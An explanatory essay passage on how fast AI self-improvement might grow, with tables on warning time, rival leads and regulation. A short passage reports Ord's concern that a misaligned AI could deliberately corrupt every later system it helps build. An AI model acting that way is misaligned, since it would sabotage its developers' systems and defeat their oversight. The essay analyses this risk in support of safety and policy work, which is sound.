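Adopting AI can also produce a large one-time gain. If coding agents double a company's research effort in one year and add nothing afterwards, efficiency grows twice as fast that year. If no other inputs grow, the rate then falls again when p is below 1, but a loop with p above 1 would look the same at first. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes the acceleration compounds, and about a year of data at the new pace can't establish that it does.

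Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial to measure how much extra capability adds to productivity. A company could test this directly by giving some teams its newest model and others the previous one, keeping staff and computing budgets the same, and comparing how much each group improved its algorithms. Repeating the trial with every new model would show whether the gain per ECI point was rising towards 15%. The teams would have to be large or the trials long, because a one-point difference between models should change research output by only 10 or 15%, and luck in individual discoveries could easily hide an effect that small.

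## What each curve means for time to react, rivals and oversight

Arguments about recursive self-improvement often conflate three questions: whether growth blows up, how fast it is over the next few years, and how high capability eventually gets. The three imaginary systems below all start with a capability of 1 and show how much the answers can differ.

| System | Does it blow up? | Capability after 5 years | Ceiling |
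|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with p = 1.1 and k = 0.1 | Yes, after 100 years | 1.7 | None |
| Linear growth with k = 10 | No | 51 | None |
| Logistic growth, tenfold a year at first | No | 990 | 1,000 |

Over the first five years, the fastest system is the only one with an upper limit, and the only system that grows to infinity in a finite time is by far the slowest. The third column is therefore much more useful than the second for planning over that period.

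### A decade of progress in a year

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* ends by warning that growth can be dangerous without blowing up or even changing shape. Suppose capability would follow a path A(t) if people did all the research, and self-improving AI changes this to A(10t). Each year then brings as much progress as people alone would make in a decade. In the power-law rule, this multiplies k by 10 and leaves p unchanged, so a linear curve stays linear and an exponential one stays exponential.

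Work that doesn't speed up along with the company's research falls behind it. During a two-month safety test, the research would advance as far as it used to in 20 months. If a law took two years to pass, the company would by then have made 20 years' worth of progress at the old pace.

Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates about a 20% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress ten or more years of AI progress into one year, and about a 60% chance that it would compress three or more. These figures are rough, and a commenter on the paper's LessWrong version objected that half the inputs to one of its main estimates came from asking five lab employees to guess.

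Forecasters have also considered a smaller speed-up. In a 2025 METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that effective computing power (the computing power used in training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which would be nearly halfway to that threefold speed-up, though at only one company.

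### From warning to danger

The exponent affects how much warning people get. Suppose they notice a problem when capability reaches half the level at which it becomes dangerous. The table shows how long they then have to respond, with k = 1.

| Growth | Warning at 5, danger at 10 | Warning at 50, danger at 100 | Warning at 500, danger at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (p = 0) | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
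| Quadratic (p = 1/2) | 1.9 years | 5.9 years | 18.5 years |
| Exponential (p = 1) | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Hyperbolic (p = 2) | 5 weeks | 4 days | 9 hours |

When p is below 1, every doubling takes longer than the last, so institutions that can cope with the early doublings should find the later ones easier. This is the best argument that slow curves leave time to adapt. But raising k tenfold divides every doubling time by 10. A quadratic loop with k = 10 takes less than ten weeks to go from 5 to 10, while an exponential one with k = 1 takes eight months.

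The shortest times in the table are unrealistic because capability rises in rounds that may each take months, but this doesn't give people more notice. If each new model is four times as capable as the last, one model might be at 40 and the next at 160, so the first warning would come with a model that is already dangerous. Ord also worries that bigger jumps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

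### A rival six months behind

The same curves also determine what a short delay costs a competitor. Suppose a rival repeats the leader's path exactly, six months later. The leader's advantage, measured as the ratio of the two capabilities, is then the factor by which the leader has grown in the past six months. With k = 1:

| Time since the leader started | Linear | Quadratic | Exponential | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
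|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 years | 1.36 | 1.46 | 1.65 | 6 |
| 0.99 years | 1.34 | 1.44 | 1.65 | 51 |
| 1 year | 1.33 | 1.44 | 1.65 | blow-up |
| 5 years | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.65 | – |
| 10 years | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.65 | – |

If a rival is always six months behind, the ratio of the leader's level to the rival's shrinks under quadratic growth, stays constant under exponential growth, and rises under hyperbolic growth. The constant ratio under exponential growth can still be large. If efficiency triples every year, a six-month lead is a factor of 1.7. At the 31-fold yearly growth that METR's estimate for Anthropic implies, it would be a factor of 5.6.

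A real rival wouldn't follow the leader's path exactly. It might catch up by copying published methods, or fall further behind because it has fewer chips. If both start at the same time but the rival has half the leader's k, the leader's advantage approaches a factor of 4 under quadratic growth. Under exponential growth it increases without limit, reaching a factor of 148 after ten years. Unequal resources can therefore separate two companies permanently even when p is below 1.

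A ceiling would let the rival catch up eventually, unless the leader had already used its advantage. Ord thinks a wider gap makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Cunningham and colleagues add that even a small difference in technical skill could become a large difference in power between companies or countries. They also warn that rapid change might give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to take control of institutions. A lead of only a year or two could do permanent damage in this way.

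### Safety research and institutions

Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. AI companies would develop new capabilities faster, but safety research, discussion inside the companies and society's understanding might not keep up. AI can also help with safety research, so the gap depends on how much each kind of research speeds up. If capability research goes ten times as fast and safety research three times as fast, then each year safety research falls behind by what used to be seven years of progress.

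He also describes a danger that doesn't depend on the growth curve. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, could deliberately corrupt every later system it helps to build. Slower growth would give people more time to notice, but the AI could still do it.

Cunningham and colleagues expect fast growth to be harder on society than the same progress spread over more years. Regulators, courts and democratic procedures may lag behind, and workers may find it more costly to change jobs. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the "China Shock", the disruption that Chinese imports caused in labour markets, which some economists think was worse because it happened so quickly.

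Some existing proposals for regulation would also become less effective as AI training grows more efficient. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that most of them rely on computing power, for example by requiring safety tests for any system trained with more than a set amount. If efficiency triples every year, then in about two years a company could stay just below such a limit and train a model that would take ten times as much computing power today. If efficiency doubles every month, this would take just over three months. Regulators would then have to follow a company's research directly and test the systems it uses internally.

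Freezing the chip supply might not be enough either, because in Forethought's analysis even a software loop that fizzled out produced nearly a year of rapid progress on fixed hardware.

Ord lists several stronger measures that would change the growth curve itself, including limits on how much capability may rise per month and compulsory pauses at set levels. A limit of 10% a month would keep growth to at most 3.1-fold a year and rule out a blow-up for as long as the limit holds. Three-month pauses between doublings would have a similar effect. With p = 2 and k = 1, ten doublings would take about three and a quarter years instead of one. But a leader with a six-month head start would lose it after two such pauses if its rival didn't pause too.

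Political opposition could slow the loop even without any such plan. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Such cancellations limit the growth of computing power, so they would do less to slow a software loop running on chips that companies already own.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

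Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made an influential case for gradual change in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted what he called a slow takeoff, in which world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the present rate.

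Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version, because it is easier, and that this version will have almost as large an effect. AI would therefore transform the world earlier than in a sudden takeoff. Governments and companies would have experience with powerful systems before they had to deal with the most powerful ones, but the most powerful ones would arrive in the middle of an upheaval.

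In a later debate, Yudkowsky objected that a slightly worse design can have a far smaller effect. Chimpanzee brains are built much like human ones, yet chimpanzees have had far less than a tenth of our influence on the world. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, while AI companies try to make every system as useful as they can. Yudkowsky also expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI's effect on the economy small until very late. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

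The record up to 2026 supports Christiano on one point, which is that AI systems only moderately good at AI research came first and companies found them useful. It doesn't show how much time will pass between those systems and much better ones.

Economic output may also be a poor warning sign. *A Slow Takeoff Might Still Look Fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else, and notes that the AI part might grow for a long time before it made much difference to the total. For example, if the AI part starts at 0.1% of the economy and grows tenfold every year while the rest grows by 3%, the whole economy grows by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third.

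| Year | AI's share of the economy at the end | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% |
| 2 | 9% | 12% |
| 3 | 48% | 80% |
| 4 | 90% | 430% |

The first one-year doubling begins early in the third year. Output grows by only about a quarter in the four years before that, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. Yet the AI part grows at the same percentage rate throughout.

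Gradual progress can also be too fast to manage. In a model by Tom Davidson, described in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The essay compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which rises without sudden jumps but is still too steep to ski safely.

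### What companies could report

Economic statistics would come too late, so most monitoring proposals would have AI companies publish figures on their own research. Each kind of figure helps answer a different question.

| Figure | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Generation times for pretraining and later training | Whether rounds are still getting shorter | Leaves out how much each round achieves |
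| Gain in research output from each new model | Whether the loop is nearing the threshold of about 15% per ECI point | Hard to measure without large trials |
| Spending on staff, experiments and running AI workers | How fast total research effort is growing | Assumes that companies spend efficiently |

The share of a company's spending that goes to each research input can change the estimate of r, the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort by averaging the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by those shares. Suppose that staff and experiments both triple in a year while the computing power for AI workers grows 100-fold. If AI workers account for 2% of spending, total research effort grows 3.2-fold. If they account for 20%, it grows sixfold. If efficiency also triples that year, simply dividing its logarithmic growth rate by that of research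 effort gives an r of 0.94 in the first case and 0.61 in the second.

They also suggest that companies gauge whether computing power is holding research back by asking their research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. A trial with randomly assigned budgets would be more reliable but more expensive.

Forethought proposes that companies continually measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted third parties. This might get around some of the secrecy that limited what METR could publish about Anthropic. The reports would have to be frequent, because if capability doubles every month, it grows eightfold between quarterly reports.

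### Why a short record cannot settle whether growth blows up

Whether capability blows up depends on the growth rule at every level, so even perfect measurements of the levels reached so far couldn't confirm or rule out a blow-up without strong assumptions about the levels not yet reached. Two invented systems show how misleading the early record can be. Both start at a capability of 1, with k = 1, and change behaviour when capability reaches 1,000.

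| | Elasticity up to 1,000 | Time to reach 1,000 | Elasticity after that | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.5 | 1.9 years | 1 | never |
| System B | 0.5 | 61 years | 2 | after about 93 years |

Measurements taken during System A's first thousandfold gain would show growth heading for a blow-up at year 2, but the blow-up never happens because the percentage growth rate stops rising. System B looks safely slower than exponential for six decades and then blows up. A new research method might cause a change like System B's, and a minimum length for each round might cause one like System A's. Ord adds that the outcome is extremely sensitive to small differences near the threshold, while measurements of intelligence are rough.

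A short record is more useful for judging speed. If capability has doubled every four months for a year, testers know roughly how long they have before the next doubling, whatever happens at much higher levels. That kind of measurement would be enough to apply a rule requiring a company to slow down whenever its systems improved faster than testers could examine them.
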